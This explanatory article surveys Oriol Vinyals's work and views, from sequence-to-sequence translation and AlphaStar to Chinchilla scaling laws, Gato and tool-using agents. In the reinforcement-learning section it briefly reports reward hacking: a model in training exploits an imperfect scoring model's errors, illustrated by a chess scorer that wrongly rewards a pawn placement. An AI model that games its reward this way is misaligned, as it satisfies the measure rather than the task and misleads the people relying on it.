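# Oriol Vinyals on scaling, generalist agents and the path to AGI

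## Who is Oriol Vinyals, and what did he build?

Oriol Vinyals is a Spanish computer scientist who works on deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. He co-created sequence-to-sequence learning, an early method for neural translation. He then led the AlphaStar project at DeepMind and, until August 2026, shared the technical leadership of Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Since 2019 he has also spoken publicly about how much progress larger models can bring, what a general-purpose agent would look like and how near the field is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all mental tasks. His views on these subjects grew out of the systems he helped build, and they are hard to judge without knowing what those systems did.

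### From StarCraft to Gemini

Vinyals played video games before he learned to program. Before university he played StarCraft, a strategy game from 1998, and he said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Oriol Vinyals* episode (April 2019) that he spent a couple of years among the top 32 players in Europe. DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019) introduced him as an ex-professional, though he said he played "pseudo professionally". At Berkeley he worked on the Overmind, a StarCraft program that used hand-written rules like "if you have more than three units, attack".

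Vinyals joined Google in 2013 after "a quick email exchange" with the engineer Jeff Dean, according to his farewell note, quoted in *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* (Constantin, 2026). He started at Google Brain, the company's deep-learning group in California. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind a year later, and Vinyals gave a talk about the Overmind at a joint meeting. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, told him he should come and do the project again, using learning instead of rules. Vinyals moved to London in 2016.

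From 2023 he and Dean were technical co-leads of Gemini. Noam Shazeer joined them in 2024 and left for OpenAI in 2026, one of several senior departures listed in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Vinyals's exit became public on 5 August 2026, the day Hassabis gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind. GeekWire reported that his last title there was research vice-president. He left with Dean, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to have AI run research experiments by itself. Google's parent company is a founding investor in the new firm and supplies its computing power.

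### Sequence-to-sequence learning

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights a little each time to bring the output closer to the desired one. By 2014 this worked well for recognising speech and objects in photographs. But the standard networks needed inputs and outputs of a fixed size, and sentences vary in length. A French translation seldom has the same number of words as the English original, or the same word order.

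In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) divided the task of translating English into French between two networks. Both were long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which process a sequence one element at a time and carry an internal state forward. The first network, the encoder, takes in the English sentence word by word. Its state after the last word, a list of 8,000 numbers, represents the whole sentence. The second network, the decoder, starts from that list. It assigns a probability to each of 80,000 French words, and the word chosen becomes part of the input for choosing the next one. The process stops when the decoder produces an end-of-sentence marker. Researchers call the units of such a sequence tokens. The tokens in this system were words, but in later models they can also be pieces of words, patches of an image or encoded actions.

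If x is the English sentence, v the encoder's summary of it and y₁ to yₙ the French words, the probability of a translation is a product of single steps:

p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | v) × p(y₂ | v, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | v, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the weights of both networks together to make this product as large as possible for the correct translations in 12 million sentence pairs. The researchers wrote no grammar rules. The one unusual step was to feed in the English sentence backwards, which raised a single model's score from 25.9 to 30.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human reference translations. Sutskever and colleagues couldn't fully explain the improvement, but they suspected that putting the first English words close to the first French ones made it easier for training to get started.

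Five such models, with their predictions combined, scored 34.8. A conventional system, which assembled translations from a statistical table of phrases, scored 33.3 on the same test. This was the first time a purely neural system had clearly beaten a conventional one on a large task. The best system of the day scored 37.0, though, and a single neural model scored below the conventional baseline. Still, in 2014 it was surprising that a generic method could compete with years of specialised work.

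Other researchers besides these three also worked on the idea. Sutskever and colleagues credited Kalchbrenner and Blunsom with being the first to map a whole sentence to a list of numbers. A few months earlier, Cho and colleagues had described a very similar pair of networks in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014), and used them to score phrases inside a conventional translation system.

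The method worked on other tasks because almost nothing in it was specific to language. Vinyals told Fridman that he once changed a line of code in the translation program so that the input was a photograph instead of a French sentence, and came in the next day to find it writing plausible captions. Translation, captioning and transcription had been separate fields with their own tools, but the same training recipe now worked for all three: turn the input into numbers, then produce the output token by token. Even then, Vinyals cautioned that the recipe needed plenty of labelled examples and still failed on data too unlike what the network had trained on.

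Running five large models to translate one sentence takes a lot of computation. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) addressed this problem with distillation, which trains a small model to match all the probabilities a large model or a group of models gives, including those for wrong answers. Those probabilities carry information that a bare label lacks, such as that a picture of a BMW is more likely to be mistaken for a garbage truck than for a carrot. In a speech-recognition test, one distilled model had a word error rate of 10.7%, the same as the ten-model ensemble it learned from, compared with 10.9% for a model of the same size with ordinary training.

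### AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, the sequel to the game Vinyals played in his youth, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time over a map that is mostly hidden from them. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, estimated that a player has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. A game runs to thousands of actions.

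Reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and reward instead of by copying examples, has to begin with more or less random actions. Vinyals told Fridman that nearly every random action at the start of a StarCraft game does harm because it pulls a worker away from mining. When the team tried this approach, the agents learned to send all their workers to attack and got stuck on that strategy.

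AlphaStar began with imitation. The team took 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% and trained a network to predict each action from everything that had happened so far. The method was the same as in translation, with game events in place of English and actions in place of French, and Vinyals called it "almost the same code". Imitation alone produced an agent that ranked above 84% of human players. The team then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus a penalty whenever the agent's choices drifted far from the human-like ones.

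A smaller experiment, with one of StarCraft's three playable factions (called races) on one map, showed how much the human games mattered. On a rating scale where a program that never acts gets 0 and the game's own "very easy" opponent gets 418, an agent with no human data reached 149, while one with human data at every stage reached 1,540. Large language models are now trained in a comparable order. Pre-training teaches a model to predict a huge body of text, images and other data, and post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, then trains it to reason, follow instructions and act.

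In chess and Go, an agent could learn well enough by playing copies of itself. StarCraft is harder because its strategies can beat one another in a cycle, which DeepMind's *AlphaStar* post of October 2019 illustrated with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that favours rock learns to favour paper, then scissors, then rock again, so it keeps training without improving. In a small experiment, agents trained only by self-play had a rating of 1,519, almost as high as agents that also practised against old opponents. But against the past versions of themselves they found hardest to beat, the self-play agents won only 46% of games on average, compared with 71% for the other group.

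Practising evenly against every past version stops the circling but wastes most of the games on opponents the agent already beats. Vinyals and colleagues therefore matched agents more often with opponents they struggled to beat. If an agent beats an opponent with probability x, its chance of playing that opponent is proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, so it never plays an opponent it always beats. A higher p favours hard opponents more strongly.

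They also filled the practice league with players meant to expose weaknesses rather than play well overall. The main agents tried to beat everyone. "Main exploiters" played only against the main agents and searched for holes in their play, while "league exploiters" searched for strategies that nobody in the league could handle. An exploiter's trick might be worthless against a sensible human, but it was still useful in training because the main agent kept meeting it until it had an answer. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating in the small experiment from 1,540 to 1,824. The full training run had twelve learning agents, lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen opponents. Vinyals described the aim as a Battle.net for agents, after the online service where human players meet.

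### The matches and the argument over fairness

An early version of AlphaStar, which could play only one race on one map, faced two professionals in December 2018. Vinyals had predicted that it would lose the first series 5–0, but it won 5–0 against Dario "TLO" Wünsch, who was not playing his usual race. It then beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, who was playing his usual race, by the same score.

Players soon objected that the winning agents received data on every visible unit across the map at once, while a human has to move a camera. MaNa later beat a prototype that also had to use the camera, which DeepMind had trained for only seven days. One reader of *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on the StarCraft site TL.net, thought the headline was misleading and that a fair one would have given the results as 10–0 for one program and 0–1 for the other.

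The other complaint was about AlphaStar's speed. In its January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind reported that the program averaged about 280 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and concluded that it had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Five days after publication, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was high because of rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either man's. The average was a poor defence anyway, because a few seconds of very fast, precise control can decide a battle. In April, Vinyals conceded to Fridman that the cap on actions was "probably set a bit too high".

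DeepMind tightened the rules for the next version, which had to use a camera view and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. TLO, who advised on the limits, wrote that its control no longer felt superhuman. He was by then a co-author of the research, so his verdict is not independent, but it has some experimental support. Removing the cap in the small experiment lowered the rating from 1,540 to 1,392, possibly because the agents focused on fine control at the expense of strategy. The camera complaint had more substance, since the camera view cut the imitation agent's win rate against the game's strongest built-in opponent from 96% to 87%.

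Under these rules, AlphaStar played on Battle.net from anonymous accounts. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races, and ranked above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Most of these were one-off games against people who did not know they were playing AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that such games do not directly measure how well it would do if opponents could study it. MaNa said he could still spot weaknesses.

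In April 2019, a few months after AlphaStar's December wins, Vinyals told Lex Fridman that the team could not claim it was "superhuman". He said that it sometimes failed to scout, and he doubted that it deeply understood what its opponent was up to. AlphaStar also didn't learn from the people it played. Vinyals explained in a second interview, the 2022 *Oriol Vinyals* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, that its weights stayed fixed after training, as they did in language models.

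In 2019, Vinyals was most bothered by how little of AlphaStar's learning carried over. The algorithm was general, and he thought it would work for almost any video game, but he said of the trained network that "those weights are useless even to play another race". A person who knows one race picks up the next one quickly, whereas AlphaStar had to start again from nothing. The October version supported both views. The same method reached Grandmaster with all three races, but it needed a separate network for each, and none of them could do anything but play StarCraft II. Vinyals wanted to stop throwing the weights away, and three years later he worked on one attempt to do so, Gato, a single network for many unrelated tasks.

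## How far does he think scaling can go?

In March 2022 Vinyals and 21 co-authors published a study of how big a language model should be. A laboratory usually knows its computing budget in advance and can train a very large model only once. It can use the budget to give the model more parameters (weights), or to train a smaller model on more text. Most laboratories had chosen larger models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on only about 300 billion tokens. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had encouraged this in 2020 by advising that a laboratory with ten times the computing power should make its model 5.5 times larger but its training data only 1.8 times larger.

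### The Chinchilla study

To check that advice, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best balance in three ways. First they trained each size of model for several different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest error at each level of computing. Then they fixed nine computing budgets and varied the size within each one. Models that were too small or too large for the budget both did worse, so the best size lay at the bottom of a valley. Finally, they fitted one formula to the results:

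L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss even a perfect model would have, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from its limited data. The constants A, B, a and b come from fitting the formula to the experiments. Researchers call a formula like this a scaling law.

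The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters (70 billion) and more than four times its data (1.4 trillion tokens), at about the same computing cost. For these two models the formula gives, with rounding:

Gopher: 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99

Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

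Chinchilla loses a little by being smaller but gains more from the extra text. The difference raises the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token only from about 13.6% to 14.4%. Hoffmann and colleagues measured a larger gap on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, where Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four.

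All three methods led to roughly the same rule, that model size and training data should grow together. With ten times the computing power, the model should be about three times larger and trained on about three times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's group partly to that group's use of the same training schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than necessary. They also acknowledged that Gopher and Chinchilla were their only two comparable runs at large scale.

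The third method contained a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a graph in the original paper and refitted the formula. The published constants fitted the data badly. They implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20, and their error margins were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. Rounding caused part of the problem. The original team confirmed that the rest came from fitting software that stopped too early.

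The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. They give losses of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla's predicted advantage shrinks by about half. But the correction strengthens the practical advice, because the formula now recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the advice held up.

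Two consequences matter for Vinyals's later views. First, returns diminish steeply. Under the corrected fit, halving the loss caused by limited model size takes a model about seven times larger, and halving the loss caused by limited data takes about seven times more text. Second, bigger models need far more text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with one trillion parameters should train on 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on 216 trillion.

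*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the figure of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget and ignores what the model costs to run afterwards. A company that expects heavy use may train a small model on far more text than the figure suggests, because every answer will then be cheaper.

### From "size matters" to "No walls in sight"

Vinyals was already qualifying his remarks on scale in 2022. In his second interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he discussed Gato, which had only about a billion parameters and usually did worse than the specialised programs it had learned from. He said "size matters" and that a larger version might begin to connect what it had read with the games it played. But he thought size would not be enough, and that the model might also need new research on how to present its data, for example by telling it in words that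 it was about to play an Atari game.

By December 2024 Vinyals was stressing the limits of scaling. DeepMind released the podcast episode *Gemini 2.0 and the evolution of agentic AI with Oriol Vinyals* that month, and The Decoder's *DeepMind Vice President sees AI on the brink of a fundamental shift* quoted his comparison of scaling to tidying a room, where the first ten minutes make a huge difference but after seven hours another ten make none. According to the transcript in Wallstreetcn's *Google Gemini head explains* (2024), he said each additional improvement of the same size takes about ten times as many parameters. He told listeners not to expect as much progress in the next three years as in the previous three.

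He gave two more reasons. Very large models have to run across many chips, and at some point the communication between them makes further growth inefficient. The supply of text is also finite. Laboratories could have a model rewrite existing text, but Vinyals noted that a rewritten internet contains no more information than the original. He hoped that rewriting might still help, since current training methods do not extract everything the text contains.

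Vinyals said that better hardware would still bring some improvement even if the design of the models stayed frozen, and that his team was also changing the architecture, the order of the data and the way it filtered out poor material. He also described a second kind of scaling, in which a finished model spends more time on a question. For example, it might summarise a hundred news articles one by one, group them and check the doubtful ones before it answers.

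Ilya Sutskever made a blunter argument the same month. He, Vinyals and Quoc Le had won an award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, for their 2014 paper on sequence-to-sequence learning, and Sutskever used his talk there to predict the end of pre-training as laboratories then practised it. He argued that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods* reported that he compared training data to fossil fuel. He expected later systems to reason and act more independently, and he suggested that researchers might find a different route to scaling, as evolution seems to have done with the brains of human ancestors.

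On 18 November 2025, the day Google released Gemini 3, Vinyals posted on X that the secret behind it was better pre-training and post-training. He rejected the popular belief that scaling was over, a subject he linked to the NeurIPS talk. He said the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any his team had seen, with "no walls in sight". He mistakenly dated the talk to 2025. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards* (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, 2024) lists the talk for 13 December 2024.

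His two statements mostly don't conflict, because they concern different things. In 2024 he was describing what happens when a laboratory adds parameters and changes little else. In 2025 he was describing the improvement from one generation to the next, which also includes better data, better architecture and other changes to pre-training. Returns to size can fall while pre-training as a whole keeps improving. His forecast is harder to defend, because he had told people to expect slower progress over three years and less than one year later reported a jump as large as any before it. He had probably underestimated how much his team could improve the training recipe, and "no walls" was probably also partly launch-day enthusiasm.

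The post also does not refute most of Sutskever's argument. Vinyals had agreed that the supply of useful data is limited, and a good result in 2025 shows only that Google had not yet run out. A week later, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), Sutskever placed the age of scaling between 2020 and 2025 and argued that the field now needed new ideas. He also pointed to a gap between models' test scores and their performance on real work. Both men had an interest in the outcome, since Vinyals was promoting a product and Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence, a company that is betting on new methods.

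### What Gemini 3 can and cannot prove

Google's launch figures for Gemini 3 Pro show large gains over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score rose from 21.6% to 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and from 4.9% to 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed so that memorised answers don't help. On GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science and where the older model was already strong, it rose from 86.4% to 91.9%.

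These tests measure the model after both pre-training and post-training. Google describes Gemini 3 Pro in its model card as a new model, not a modified version of an older one, so outsiders can infer that it had a new pre-training run, but not how much of the gain came from that run. Google did not publish the number of parameters, the amount of data or the computing power. Only Google could separate the effects of the two stages, by comparing the models before post-training or by giving both the same post-training.

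Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, emphasised other causes. In December 2025 he attributed Gemini's recent improvement mainly to its ability to follow instructions, its coverage of more languages and its use of tools and code, according to LongPort's *How can Gemini turn the tide?*. Much of that usually comes from post-training. His account is consistent with that of Vinyals, who had credited both pre-training and post-training, but it makes Gemini 3 weak evidence for pre-training alone.

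The evidence from 2026 suggests that scaling still improves models, but that a model's size is a poor measure of the scaling behind it. In *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, a conversation at the launch of Gemini 3.5 Flash published by The Transcript Desk, Vinyals said he had not expected each new Flash model, the light and fast version, to keep matching or beating the previous generation's larger Pro model. The trend seemed to him to be accelerating. Distillation, the technique he had worked on with Hinton and Dean, is part of the explanation, so the small models still depend on someone training a large one.

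Research on scaling laws supports the same conclusion. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) reviews studies in which the best model size depends on the mixture of data and the cost of running the model. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with the way Kaplan's law linked size and data. On one large collection of training runs, this reduced the error in predictions for larger models from 1.48 to 0.47, but for the most distant predictions the error fell only from 2.46 to 2.32. Loss still falls regularly as models grow, but forecasts are least reliable far beyond the runs already completed, where laboratories make their most expensive decisions.

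### Looking for knowledge in video

If written text is running out, video is an obvious source of more training data. Vinyals said in 2024 that nobody had yet made full use of it, and he returned to the point on Jacob Effron's podcast Unsupervised Learning on 22 May 2026. In Z Finance's transcript of the interview, *对话Gemini负责人* (2026), he said that models had absorbed much of what people have written down. Images and video hold a different kind of knowledge, and he was not sure that the field had seen their "GPT moment", when training on a huge amount of raw material suddenly produces broad understanding.

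He used gravity as a test case, asking whether a model could work out the law by which things fall from enough video, with no text. Current models learn from video mostly with the help of captions or other descriptions, which link the images to words. That works, but only a small share of the world's video has a good description. Without the words, a model may still learn that dropped objects speed up, but it has no way to connect that pattern to the concept of gravity.

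It would also be hard to know whether the attempt had succeeded, because a model that has read physics textbooks can explain gravity without having learned anything from video. Vinyals suggested borrowing from older work on translation without paired sentences, in which researchers line up the internal representations of two languages. They might line up a video model with a language model in the same way, then see whether the language model can describe what the video model has learned. He called this early research that was not ready to scale up, and he was unsure whether AI would need it.

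Such a video model would be one kind of world model, a model that represents how the world looks and changes well enough to simulate it. Vinyals distinguished two senses of the term. In the older sense, the model compresses a scene into objects and movements and drops irrelevant detail. In the newer sense, it works as a renderer. For example, a user of Google's Gemini Omni can describe an action in words, and the model generates video of what would follow. The results of scale alone had already surprised him in this area. The Transcript Desk reports that, in the conversation with the other Gemini leaders, he recalled that objects in generated video used to vanish when they turned around. Researchers once expected to have to write code by hand to keep objects consistent, but the consistency emerged from larger training runs on more mixed data.

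A good simulator could also produce experience that is slow or dangerous to collect in reality. A robot or a driverless car could practise in many generated scenes, and data from real robots could help correct the simulator. Vinyals was cautious about how soon this would work. To pick up an object, a robot needs to predict forces and movement very precisely and have a sense of touch, for which there is hardly any data. He expected world models to help robots plan actions before helping with fine hand control, according to Z Finance.

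### Why reinforcement learning runs short of data

Vinyals also saw room to grow in post-training. He described it as almost untouched in his Gemini 3 post, and he held the same view in 2026. But he also thought that language models are short of data for reinforcement learning in a way that game-playing programs never were, according to the notes to Unsupervised Learning's *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning*.

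Every new match of a game is a fresh problem and the rules determine who won, so AlphaStar could keep generating its own training data for as long as it had computing power. A language model needs a stock of worthwhile tasks and a reliable method for judging its answers, and for many tasks no such method exists. In 2024 Vinyals gave the example of poetry, where even people disagree about which of two poems is better.

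Laboratories get around this by training a second model on people's preferences to score the answers. Vinyals guessed that such a scoring model might be right about 80% of the time, and he explained that the model in training will exploit its mistakes. If a faulty scoring program for chess treated a pawn on some odd square as a sure win, the player would learn to put a pawn there. A third model to check the scoring model would also need reliable training data. Human experts could provide it, but they can't review ten thousand answers every few seconds. Wallstreetcn reports Vinyals saying that this is why reinforcement learning for language models had been fairly short.

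Language models also learn less from each attempt. In a May 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Eric Jang compared them with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo searches ahead and finds a better move at every turn, so it learns from every position in a game. With a simple form of reinforcement learning, a language model may write more than 100,000 tokens and receive a single score at the end. The training process then has to identify which of those tokens affected the score.

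Mathematics and programming are the main exceptions. A computer can check a numerical answer against the right one or run code to see whether it works, so these subjects offer something close to the clear win or loss of a game. Vinyals said that this training generalises surprisingly well to other areas. He wanted post-training to produce a more basic ability to learn new rules, adapt to unfamiliar settings and improve with experience.

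This is plausible because a reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps in ordinary language and uses the same weights whatever the subject. Reinforcement learning on a proof can reward the model for splitting a problem into parts, noticing an error and going back. Those habits are just as useful when it plans a trip or compares news reports. The argument is more convincing for tasks with facts to check than for poetry, where there is still no good way to measure improvement.

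Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has a more basic objection. He argues that language models learn from what people have written rather than from the results of their own actions. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says they amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He and his former student Khurram Javed, who co-founded Oak Lab with him, call synthetic data "a big mistake". They think the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its picture of the world. If they are right, there is a limit to how far rewritten text and simulated worlds can take Vinyals's approach.

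Vinyals had conceded part of this in 2022, when he told Fridman that language models were "passive observers" of their data. Reinforcement learning has since given them a limited kind of experience, because they try things and their weights change according to the result. This training normally ends before the public uses the model. Vinyals and Sutton still disagree about where learning should start. Vinyals starts with imitation, which AlphaStar needed. Chess and Go programs learned without it, but they had fixed rules and could play an unlimited number of games. Sutton wants agents to learn in a world without fixed rules or unlimited practice.

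## What does he mean by a generalist agent?

In his July 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Vinyals defined an agent as a model that can act in an environment, receive a new observation and act again. By that standard, a language model that only writes text is not an agent. A generalist agent acts in many environments with the same weights. His example was Gato, which DeepMind had released two months earlier with Vinyals as one of its 20 authors.

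### How Gato works

AlphaStar had learned the basics of one game by predicting the next action in a sequence. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, applied the same idea to hundreds of tasks at once. They first needed a common format for data as different as a sentence, a photograph and the angle of a robot's elbow. Gato turns all of it into tokens:

- It splits text into pieces of words, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
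- It cuts an image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and takes them row by row. A small network turns each square into a list of numbers.
- It represents button presses as whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- It scales joint angles, forces and other continuous values to between −1 and 1, sorts them into 1,024 bins and numbers the bins from 32,000 to 33,023. A force of 0.5 falls in bin 768 and becomes token 32,768.

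The tokens form one sequence, which goes into a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It has about 1.2 billion parameters and predicts each token from the ones before it. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

loss = − Σ mᵢ × log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

Here sᵢ is the token at position i, and p is the probability the network gave it. The factor mᵢ is 1 for text and actions and 0 for images and sensor readings, so only errors on text and actions count. Gato was trained to predict which button an expert would press, but not what the screen would show next.

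One of Gato's tasks was to stack coloured blocks with a real robot arm. Gato first receives the opening 1,024 tokens of a recording of another agent completing the task, which is its only indication of what the task is. The robot then supplies two camera images and readings from its joints and gripper. Gato adds these to the sequence, followed by a separator, and produces an action one token at a time. Software converts the tokens back into speeds for the arm and a command for the gripper. The arm moves, the cameras take new pictures and the cycle repeats 20 times a second. Reed and colleagues kept the model small so it could run at this speed.

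Gato's short context was a serious limitation. At each timestep, the robot's two camera images of 128 by 128 pixels take up 128 tokens, so a window of 1,024 tokens holds fewer than eight timesteps, or less than half a second of the robot's past. A cache of earlier computations extended this somewhat at run time, but Gato was trained without it.

### What Gato could do

Eight of Gato's 604 tasks used text and images, and the other 596 were control tasks, mostly in games and simulations. Gato learned entirely by imitation. For the simulated tasks, DeepMind recorded specialist agents that had learned through reinforcement learning and kept the episodes that reached at least 80% of the expert's score. A specialist therefore had to master each of these tasks before Gato could learn it.

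Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 tasks, about three-quarters of the total, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the expert's score. It matched or beat the average human in 23 of 51 Atari games. Its language skills were much weaker. Asked for three captions of one photograph, it described pistachios on a bowl, then a bowl and a glass of liquid, then banana bread beside a cup of coffee.

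Reed and colleagues also compared versions with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. After training on the same amount of data, the larger versions did consistently better.

In the robot test, Gato had to stack blocks whose shapes were missing from its training data. It did about as well as a program built only for stacking. For three of the five sets of shapes, Gato succeeded in 24.5%, 50.5% and 66.5% of attempts, compared with 23%, 39.3% and 66% for the specialist.

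In a harder version, the robot had to put the blue block on the green one, whereas in all of Gato's training data it had put the red block on the blue one. Reed and colleagues collected 500 human demonstrations in less than three hours and fine-tuned Gato, training its weights a little further on the new task. It then succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts. This is the best evidence that Gato could reuse what it had learned, though the new task was very close to an old one.

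The team tested the 364-million-parameter version on four less familiar tasks, with mixed results. Training on all the other data helped most with balancing a pole on a cart and with a simulated assembly task. For these two, training on text and images alone was useless or even harmful. It did help with collecting apples in a 3D maze, probably because the maze looks somewhat like a natural photograph, but training on other mazes was enough to get close to the maximum score. In the Atari game Boxing, a network that started with random weights learned better than any pre-trained one.

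### Was scale all that remained?

Nando de Freitas, who oversaw the Gato project, concluded from these results that "it's all about scale now" and that the game was over. He wrote this on Twitter in May 2022 in response to a sceptical article. Besides making models bigger, he listed the remaining problems as making them safer and more efficient and giving them smarter memory, more kinds of input and better data.

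Tristan Greene, who wrote the article for The Next Web, compared Gato to a console with 600 games, not to one game that people can play in 600 ways. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of deep learning, argued that larger models were still unreliable and that the field needed new ideas.

Greene's comparison is wrong about the mechanism, since Gato's tasks all share the same weights and the block-stacking result shows that sharing can help. But the Atari results support his doubt. Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same design and size on Atari alone, and it beat the average human in 44 games, almost twice as many as Gato. They took this as a sign that a larger Gato would do better. The result also suggests that learning other tasks made Gato worse at Atari, although the specialist had the advantage of training only on those games. *Retrospectives on the Embodied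 AI Workshop* (2022) likewise concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from one shared framework.

Vinyals stood between the two sides because he thought size mattered but would not be enough. He suggested to Fridman, for example, that actions could be expressed in ordinary language. Gato had to learn that a certain number meant "up" in an Atari game. If the action were the word "up" instead, the model could use what it had learned from text about directions, and might also correct itself more easily.

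### Teaching a model without retraining it

Vinyals most wanted a generalist to be able to learn new tasks after training. OpenAI's GPT-3 had shown how this could work in language. A user writes a few examples of a task into the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. Its weights stay fixed, but its predictions change because they depend on everything in the sequence so far.

Vinyals compared prompting to nearest-neighbour classification, an old method that labels a new picture by finding the most similar picture in a labelled collection. Adding examples to the collection teaches the system something new without training. With prompting, the examples can also be sentences or actions, and the network makes a far richer comparison than a simple measure of distance.

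Gato could do only part of this. Prompts could specify which familiar task it should perform, but in early tests, prompting it with demonstrations of a new environment did not significantly improve its performance there. The context was too short to hold enough of a demonstration, so the team had to fine-tune the weights. Vinyals gave Fridman a more positive account, saying Gato showed that prompting could work for simple Atari games.

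He hoped that within five to ten years a person would be able to teach a trained model StarCraft by talking to it. The person might upload the game's Wikipedia page and point out good moves, and the model might ask whether it had played well. The model wouldn't have to match AlphaStar. He thought 20% performance across all tasks would be a good next step after systems that outscored humans in a single game.

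Vinyals wanted to reuse weights from earlier models, but Gato was trained from scratch. His example of a better approach was Flamingo, another DeepMind model from spring 2022 that he had worked on. The team froze Chinchilla's weights and added about 10 billion parameters, some of them from a network already trained to process images. Training then changed only the added parts. The resulting model could discuss pictures, and it kept Chinchilla's ability to learn from a few examples. Given some photographs of sums with their answers, it could solve the sum in the next photograph.

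Flamingo did not fully solve the problem. Vinyals pointed out that a laboratory would still have to decide what to do when a better language model replaced Chinchilla, and he called it "extraordinarily hard" to grow a trained network into a larger one. But later research mostly followed Flamingo's approach. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) identifies the computing power needed to train from scratch as a bottleneck for general agents, and describes researchers building on pre-trained models instead. According to the paper, Gato was still the agent with the most diverse set of control tasks three years after its release, so nobody had simply built a much bigger one.

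### A "digital body"

By December 2024, Vinyals was talking less about the network and more about the tools around it. The Decoder quoted him comparing a language model to a "CPU", a computer's central processor, which now needed a "digital body". According to Wallstreetcn, he meant access to search engines, a place to run code the model had written, and control of a web browser, all inside a sandbox that limits what the model can do by accident.

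He used StarCraft as his example again. A model might watch videos of the game, read forums, download the game and practise, working on its weaknesses. After a few weeks it would email its user to say it was ready to play. In 2022 he had imagined a person teaching the model, but this one would teach itself. It would also need much less knowledge in its weights than Gato did, because it could look things up and try them out.

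Vinyals returned to the subject in May 2026, just after Google announced a consumer agent called Spark. In the Unsupervised Learning interview, according to Z Finance's transcript, he said his team made the model as good as possible, built a system around it, improved the two together and repeated the process. The model and the system depend on each other. For example, a model with a search tool has to learn when to search and how far to trust the results, and changing the tool changes what the model has to learn.

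Developers call the code around a model its scaffolding. It supplies the tools, divides a job into steps and may assign those steps to several copies of the model. People write most of it by hand, but Vinyals expected models to take over this work and create the tools and helper agents each task needs. The idea resembles Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods which use more computing power tend to overtake systems built on human knowledge. Systems that learned to play StarCraft had overtaken the Overmind's hand-written rules in the same way.

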